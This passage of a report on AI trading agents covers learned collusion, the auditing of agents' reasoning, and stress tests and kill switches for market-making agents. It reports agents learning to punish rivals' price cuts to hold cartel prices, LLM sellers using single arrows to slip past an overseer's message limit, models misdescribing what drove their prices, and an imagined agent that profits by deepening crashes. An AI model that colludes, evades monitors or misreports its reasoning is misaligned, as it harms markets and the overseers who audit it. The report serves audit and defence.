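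In training, the agent would have earned 5% more by answering a cheat with a price well below the competitive level than by matching, because the program then stopped cheating for ten periods. None of the language models learned this price war unaided, because they hardly ever tried it. In each run, Qwen3-0.6B tried it between 5 and 23 times in roughly 40,000 answers to a cheat. When the researchers replaced one answer in ten with a price war and trained the agent as if it had chosen that answer itself, it learned the strategy in all four runs. Q-learning agents, which try every price, discovered it in 49 of 50 runs but needed thirty times as much experience.

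So although more experimentation is the usual remedy for bad learning, it can also teach agents to punish. A designer who increases it should rerun the deviation tests.

### Choosing rivals is part of designing the reward

In the first three rows of the table, the agent's reward was the same discounted sum of its own profits, and only the rival differed. Depending on the rival, the agent learned to compete, to charge a high price without defending it, or to charge a high price and defend it. A designer who specifies the reward formula but chooses training rivals for convenience therefore leaves part of what the agent learns unspecified.

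Training against more aggressive rivals may help. When the cheating program cut its price in 80% of periods instead of half, the agent learned to charge about the competitive price and ignore cuts in all three runs that rewarded later profit. The designer still has to test the agent against rivals it did not train with. In two of the nine runs against the original cheating program, the agent looked like those from the other runs during training, but copies of it drove each other's prices down to cost or below.

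Rewarding only current profit prevented both the high prices and the matching, but it would suit a market maker badly because the gain or loss on a position arrives later. Another option, which Tran and Yu did not test, is to hide rivals' past quotes. This would still reward future profit, although an agent might infer a price cut from the customers it loses.

The trained language models had at most 4 billion parameters and were trained on about 100,000 periods of play, compared with millions for the Q-learning agents. Larger models or longer training could produce strategies that these runs missed. Neither market has an order book or inventories. In the language models' version of Kyle's market, the price rule was fixed, so a cartel would have gained at the expense of the market maker rather than the noise traders. The method should transfer to quoting agents more easily than the numerical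 results, provided the firm can copy the agent and run it in a replica of its market.

### Models that work from a prompt

Models that received only a prompt rarely punished. Among traders without instructions to punish, including some of the trained ones, 2 of 140 tests showed a significant response, fewer than the roughly three expected by chance. Many of these models hardly adjusted their orders to the amount of noise trading, so the same pair could appear to compete fiercely in one market and collude in another. GPT-5.5 traded almost exactly at the competitive intensity.

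In the pricing game, GPT-5.2 was the only one of nine models to punish price cuts. It matched a 10% cut in full, whereas a rival interested only in current profit would have matched 37% of it. But it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. When Tran and Yu told it to maximise profit in the current period only, it matched 45% of the cut, close to the baseline. One sentence about the goal can therefore determine whether a prompted agent punishes. GPT-5.2 was also the only commercial model they tested at high reasoning effort, so the result is weak evidence of how often newer models would punish.

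### Language models in auctions

The pricing game has no buyers who can bargain. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) used language models as both buyers and sellers in a market where both post offers, as in an order book. Five sellers valued each lot of metal at 80, and five buyers valued it at 100. Each could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. In the results below, all the sellers were GPT-4.1.

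| Conditions for the sellers | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 87.71 | 613 |
| Messages to each other | 90.52 | 451 |
| Messages, with an overseer | 86.24 | 365 |
| Messages, with pressure from the chief executive | 96.26 | 378 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | 96.16 | 450 |

The overseer was another model that read the sellers' messages and could limit those messages to five characters. Some sellers then tried to coordinate with single arrows. Oversight lowered prices, but it had almost no effect once the chief executive threatened to decommission sellers with thin margins.

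Higher prices did not bring higher profits, so the sellers must have sold far fewer lots. The pressure message also said that management was tracking the average price of closed trades, which gives each seller a reason to hold out for more without any coordination. The competitive benchmark of 90 is questionable too, because with five buyers and five sellers, every price between 80 and 100 balances supply and demand, so 96 is within the competitive range. The experiment is better evidence that prompts change prices than that the sellers formed a cartel.

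Language models may also fail to reach a clear competitive price without colluding. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith in which human traders approached the competitive price over five rounds. The new version had 11 buyers and 11 sellers with different private price limits, a competitive price of 2.00 and six profitable trades per round.

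| Traders | Average price in round 5 | Typical distance from 2.00 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans in 1962 | 2.03 | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.13 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.82 | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.24 | 28.1% |

GPT-5.4 agents improved their offers a cent at a time and often ran out of turns before trading. They realised only 36 to 67% of the possible gains from trade, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini reached 91% in its best round. Agrawal and colleagues treated one-cent price changes as a possible signal between colluding sellers. Struski and colleagues saw the same small steps from both buyers and sellers, and warn that neither these steps nor prices above the competitive level are reliable signs of collusion. A reviewer should first measure how far the same model's prices are from the competitive price when it has no chance to collude.

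### Why written reasoning is a poor test

Language models often write out their reasoning before acting, and this text could be searched for signs of collusion. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested this by comparing what nine models wrote about their prices, in pricing games with two or three firms, with the influences estimated from the price record. The most collusive model was open about its cooperative intent but misdescribed what drove its prices. GPT-5 described the influences most accurately in the three-firm game and still charged more than the competitive price, so accurate reasoning was not a sign of competitive behaviour. The accuracy score is fairly crude, though. With three firms, it covers only six possible links between them, and a model gets credit for a link if it mentions that rival in about 2% of rounds.

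Agents that are competing too hard can also talk about coordinating. Tran and Yu let pairs of Qwen3-8B traders exchange messages, and about 80% of the messages proposed acting together. More than half proposed trading more, whereas a cartel needs its members to trade less, and the traders lost money. No trader threatened the other or responded when the other deviated. In the pricing game, open models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated.

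Ren and colleagues therefore rank an agent's own reasoning as the weakest kind of audit evidence, below records of its actions and repeated runs of its decisions. The reasoning can still help auditors decide which deviations to force. GPT-5.2 wrote in some of its plans that it should match a rival's price cut immediately, and in the main tests it did. Tran and Yu then rebuilt one of its cartel-like sessions with the same history and plan, but told it to maximise current profit. In four tests, it followed the cuts by an average of only 0.40, about as much as a rival with no intention of punishing.

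## Testing what the agent does to a market under stress

An agent can keep its position small, avoid trying to move prices and undercut its rivals, and still make a crisis worse by being cautious. When prices become volatile, a prudent agent sells what it holds and quotes lower. If enough agents do this at the same time, their selling adds to the volatility they are reacting to.

### When every agent cuts its position at once

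If volatility in the inventory example doubles from 2 to 4, the 2008 formula widens the spread from 1.69 to 2.89, and an agent holding five units moves its quotes down by 8 instead of 2. The exact quotes react much less as long as customers keep arriving, but many customers leave in a crisis.

| Volatility | Fill rate *A* | Downward shift for five units, 2008 formula | Downward shift for five units, exact quotes |
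|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 140 | 2.0 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 140 | 8.0 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 14 | 8.0 | 1.4 |

With a tenth of the usual customers, the agent expects to be stuck with its position for longer, so it offers a discount more than five times as large as in calm conditions.

Firms often cap risk directly as well. Suppose 100 agents each hold five units, and their owners cap each agent's risk deduction from the inventory model, ½γσ²q², at 5.0. Each agent can then hold at most 10/σ units, which is exactly five when volatility σ is 2. Each unit sold lowers the price by 0.01. The agents measure volatility from the whole price change over one unit of time, so if their own selling lowers the price by *F*, the variance rises by *F*².

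News now raises volatility to 4. The cap falls to 2.5 units, the agents together sell 250 units, and the price drops by 2.5. Measured variance rises from 16 to 22.25, a volatility of 4.7, so the cap tightens to 2.1 units and the agents sell again. The process stops when each agent holds two units. By then their selling has lowered the price by 3 in total, and volatility is √(16 + 9), or 5.

| Number of agents | Final volatility | Units each agent still holds | Price fall from their selling |
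|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 200 | 8.7 | 1.2 | 7.7 |

Going from 100 agents to 200 makes the extra volatility nearly five times as large. No agent has a reason to prevent this. When one of 100 agents sells three units, the price falls by 0.03. The seller loses 0.06 on the two units it keeps, while the other 99 agents lose 5.94 in total. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) similarly says that firms' private incentives to use AI agents may not take account of markets becoming more prone to sharp movements.

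Several things would damp the loop. If each agent had started with two units, the cap of 2.5 would not have forced anyone to sell. If half the agents had been short, they would have bought while the others sold. Market makers tend to be on the same side in a crash, though, because they have all been buying from the same wave of sellers. Outside buyers who absorbed half the selling would reduce the final volatility to 4.2. Agents that measured volatility over a longer period would sell more slowly, but they would also be slower to detect a real increase in risk.

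The choice of reward also affects how the agent trades under stress. The ordinary quadratic penalty, φq², has a fixed weight, so in theory the agent's quotes do not shift further when volatility rises. The penalty on squared revaluation grows with volatility, which protects the owner better but trains the agent to shed its position at the same time as everybody else.

### The crash of May 6, 2010

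US share prices fell by several percent within minutes on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, and recovered most of that loss almost as quickly. The two US market regulators reconstructed the event in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. At 2:32 p.m., with markets already unsettled, a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. It aimed to make up 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price or time.

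High-frequency traders were among the first buyers and built up a net position of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44, they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce it. They were also trading rapidly with each other, which raised volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster. In a 14-second period after 2:45, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their net position. Standing offers to buy had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level.

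At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover. But in individual shares, many firms' systems had paused because prices were moving so fast, and some firms stopped quoting altogether. Orders then matched against placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to be filled, some of them at a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

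*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun, 2017) used records that identified each trading account and found that the high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. These firms kept their usual small inventories, which is what a position penalty trains an agent to do. Their combined position of 3,300 contracts was about 4% of what the fund wanted to sell, so by keeping their inventories small they left nearly all of the order for others to buy. The cause of the crash is still disputed. US authorities later prosecuted a London trader whose spoofing, they said, had contributed to the imbalance that day.

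The crash is not typical of automated market making. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) studied the gradual automation of quotes on the New York Stock Exchange in 2003 and found that more algorithmic trading narrowed spreads in large-cap stocks. *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* (Brogaard et al., 2018) found that fast traders on average supplied liquidity even during extreme moves in a single stock, but took more than they supplied when several stocks made extreme moves at once. A stress test on one asset can therefore miss this change from supplying liquidity to taking it.

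### Agents that trade on value and agents that trade on order flow

In his 2024 speech, Hall described two imaginary trading agents that would make a shock worse in different ways. One, called Val, estimates what assets are worth and trades when prices differ from its estimates. If Val outperforms people, money moves to it and its competitors leave. Prices become more accurate, but more of the market depends on one way of thinking. As more money chases the same opportunities, firms must borrow more to maintain their returns, so a surprise does more damage. Hall compared this to Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel laureates among its founders that nearly collapsed in 1998.

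The other agent, Flo, predicts what other traders will have to do. If it expects more selling, it sells an asset that is already cheap. Hall worries that Flo would learn that it profits most from instability, and would then try to enlarge any shock. Nobody would notice this on an ordinary day, because the opportunity would not arise. In earlier experiments, trained speculators inflated bubbles at the expense of trend followers, which suggests that the incentive exists where other traders react predictably.

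Hall presented this as a thought experiment. He accepted that a market of neural networks could be as varied as one of people, if the networks used different data and worked over different periods. But he expected them to converge, based on the intuition that once firms agree on the best design, nobody will pay for the alternatives.

Events in 2026 show that convergence is dangerous even without AI. According to the Bank of England, a small number of hedge funds with similar strategies unwound shared positions after war broke out in the Middle East. They cut their net borrowing against UK government bonds by 21%, or £19 billion, and their selling amplified the rise in yields. Two-year UK yields rose by one percentage point. The market kept working, which is also evidence that a large joint sale need not cause a crash if others keep lending and buying.

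### The Bank of England's warnings

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) adopted both of Hall's concerns. Firms that rely on the same few models or data sets might take similar positions and have to sell at the same time. Autonomous models might also learn that stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. The document also gave reasons for optimism. Better risk management could leave fewer firms with positions they are forced to sell, and more personalised investment portfolios could make investors less alike.

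By March 2026, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee still found little evidence that firms used advanced AI in core trading. Firms thought the systems' unpredictability outweighed the possible gains. The committee expected this to change, perhaps quickly.

In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that AI capabilities had surprised central banks that spring and might do so again. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* quotes her warning that agents responding alike to the same triggers "could amplify volatility in stress", especially if their objectives drifted from those they were originally given. She doubted that a human could approve every action, and said the Bank was considering safeguards that would limit or stop trading across a whole market.

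In November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) added that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. Its summary links agents mainly to cyber and operational risks. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) covers the part on markets, where the committee notes that harm could arise even if every agent does what its owner intended. The 100 agents above are an example. Hall also warned that month that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

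To test these ideas, the Bank is building a simulated market with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), in which language models manage portfolios. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) sets out the plan to compare these models with rule-based managers and find out what makes their decisions more or less alike. In a letter to members of parliament, quoted by Claw Times, Breeden wrote that the simulations would also explore how agents' objectives should take account of public policy. The project was still running in late November, so the warnings rest mainly on reasoning about incentives and on past crises.

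### Language models in simulated markets

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic experiments on herding, in which each trader has a private clue about an asset's value and can also see what earlier traders did. Language models relied mostly on their own clue and followed the crowd less than people do, which would make bubbles less likely. When explicitly guided towards maximising profit, however, the models could be induced to herd where herding was the best choice. A few words about the goal therefore changed how similar the agents' trades were, which matters to anyone who writes "maximise profit" in a prompt.

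Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, found more worrying behaviour in a 20-round market. Each trader started with 100 units of cash and four shares. A share paid 0.4 or 1.0 per round with equal chance, and cash earned 5% interest, so a share was worth 0.7/0.05, or 14, throughout. Ouyang and Sui tested 14 models, using either 20 copies of one model or 12 copies each of two. The models expected recent price rises to continue and traded on those expectations much more consistently than human investors do. They also tended to sell winning positions and keep losing ones. During bubbles, their written reasoning described chasing momentum and riding the bubble.

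The two experiments are compatible. Hansen and Lee's traders had private information to rely on, while traders in Ouyang and Sui's market all knew the same facts and had to predict what the others would do mainly from past prices. An agent that behaves sensibly with a good signal may follow the trend when the signal disappears, as it might in a crisis.

Ouyang and Sui also changed the prompts. Instructions that suppressed particular biases made bubbles significantly smaller, and instructions that encouraged the biases made them larger. This is good evidence that prompts can affect a whole market, but the size of the effect may not carry over to real markets. The traders started with 25 units of cash for every share, and interest and dividends raised this to nearly 90 by the end. So much spare cash can keep a bubble going for a long time, and experiments with people have found that it makes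 bubbles larger.

The market also left out the events the Bank of England fears most. Traders could not borrow or sell short, so nobody had to sell. All orders cleared together once per round, so traders could not race to sell first, and there were no market makers who could withdraw. These experiments are therefore more informative about how agents form similar opinions than about how a crash unfolds.

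### A stress test for one agent

The designer needs a simulator where prices respond to orders and some traders buy when prices are low. As in the earlier tests, the designer should run each scenario with the agent, without it, and with a benchmark market maker in its place, using the same random draws each time.

| Shock | How to apply it | Signs of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility | Make price moves two and four times as large, once with lasting news and once with a disturbance that fades | The agent sells into a fall that later reverses, or stays away after calm returns |
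| One-sided order flow | Send ten sell orders for every buy order | The agent stops bidding well before its position limit, or sells with market orders |
| Copies of the agent | Run 1, 10 and 100 copies with the same total capital | The price falls further as the number of copies rises |
| Loss of a data feed | Freeze or delay one feed for five seconds | Old quotes stay in the book, or new ones are slow to return |

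Keeping total capital constant in the third test separates the effect of similarity from the effect of size. If 100 copies cause a much deeper fall than 100 agents with different training, the likely cause is that the copies act alike. The designer can also divide volatility with the agents by volatility without them. In the worked example, this ratio is 1.25 for 100 agents and about 2.2 for 200, so the agents would have seemed harmless in a test with only a few copies.

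Four measurements cover most of what customers would notice. Time quoting is the share of the period in which the agent offers to buy and sell at least a minimum size within a stated distance of the mid-price. Depth is the volume on offer within that distance, across the whole market. For the spread, the designer should calculate what a customer arriving at a random moment would pay, using the next available price when the agent isn't quoting. A simple average of the agent's quoted spreads would favor an agent that quotes 1.40 for half the period and then stops over one that quotes 2.00 throughout. Recovery is the time until depth and spread return to, say, within 10% of their earlier levels.

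To look for behaviour like Flo's, the designer can plot the agent's profit against the size of the shock and check which way the agent traded in the first minutes. The direction matters because a market maker that keeps buying through a temporary fall, and so trades against the move, also earns more when the fall is deeper. An agent that profits by selling into such a fall has made it worse.

Hall recommends adversarial methods for finding stress scenarios, because a neural network may react abruptly to a tiny change in its inputs. The adversary should be rewarded for how much further the price falls when the agent is present, rather than for the market maker's losses, as in Spooner and Savani's experiments. Hall also wants firms to repeat these tests, since an agent that keeps learning may forget what it learned about rare events.

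None of these tests can predict how long a real crash would last, because recovery in a simulator depends on how many patient buyers the designer included. They are better for comparing two versions of an agent in the same simulated market.

### Paying the agent to stay

The simplest way to fix this in the reward is to pay the agent for quoting. In the information example, a market maker that keeps its half-spread at 0.20 loses 0.10 per arriving trader when three in ten are informed and 0.30 when half are. A payment of 0.10 per arriving trader would therefore keep the agent in the market through mild stress but not severe stress. The payment also has to require a minimum size and a maximum spread, or the agent can collect it for quotes that nobody would want.

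If the payment exists only in the training reward, the agent will lose its owner real money, and someone has to be willing to bear that loss. An exchange can do this by charging the agent lower fees, which spreads the cost among everyone who benefits from a working market.

European Union rules that took effect in 2018 combine a duty with such incentives. A firm whose algorithms regularly make markets on an exchange must sign an agreement to quote both sides, in similar sizes and at competitive prices, for at least half of each day's trading hours. On an exchange open for eight and a half hours, the firm can therefore be absent for more than four, and an agent rewarded for profit will tend to be absent during the worst hours. The duty also lapses in exceptional circumstances, such as volatility extreme enough to trigger safeguards in most instruments in a market segment. Exchanges with market-making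 schemes must offer incentives for quoting in stressed but not exceptional conditions. A designer who wants the agent to be useful in a crisis should separately measure how long it quotes during the most volatile hours.

### Limits, switches and halts

A position limit can damp the loop or drive it, depending on its form. The risk cap in the worked example tightened as volatility rose, which forced the agents to sell. With a fixed limit of two units, they would have had no excess to sell at a volatility of 4, but they would have bought less from customers in calm markets. Hall wants firms to give trading agents strict stop-loss limits, but he also warns that firms with similar stop-loss rules can end up selling together. A limit that stops the agent from adding to its position is safer for the market than one that makes it sell immediately, though it leaves the owner with more risk.

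A kill switch stops an agent immediately. EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unfilled orders in an emergency. This helps the market when the agent is selling into a crash, but it removes a buyer when the agent is still buying from desperate sellers. If a hundred firms used their switches together, they could empty the order book. The firm also still holds the agent's position after using the switch, so it needs a simpler program or a person ready to take over the position and reduce it slowly. The stress test should include this handover.

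A trading halt applies to everyone, so it does not depend on any one firm noticing a problem. The five-second pause in 2010 worked because it gave buyers time to return. On August 24, 2015, however, more than a thousand halts in US shares and funds made it harder for market makers to work out what the funds were worth. An agent trained with halts might also learn to sell just before one. The simulator should therefore include halts, and the designer should check how the agent behaves as the price approaches the trigger.

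Limits, switches and halts belong outside the reward because crashes are rare. Suppose a habit adds 0.20 a day to the agent's reward but worsens a crash that happens on one day in a thousand. A penalty of 100 for that crash subtracts only 0.10 a day on average, so the agent still gains from the habit. A penalty of 1,000 would outweigh the gain on average, but a training run of 500 days has a 61% chance of containing no crash, and the agent would learn nothing from the penalty in such a run. The designer can add more crashes to the training data, but only of kinds that somebody has thought of. A limit in a separate program works the first time, even in a crash that nobody foresaw, provided the agent cannot change the program or the data it uses.

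A reward can work better than a fixed rule for teaching the agent to set quote width and manage everyday inventory, because the right choices change from minute to minute and the agent gets plenty of practice making them.
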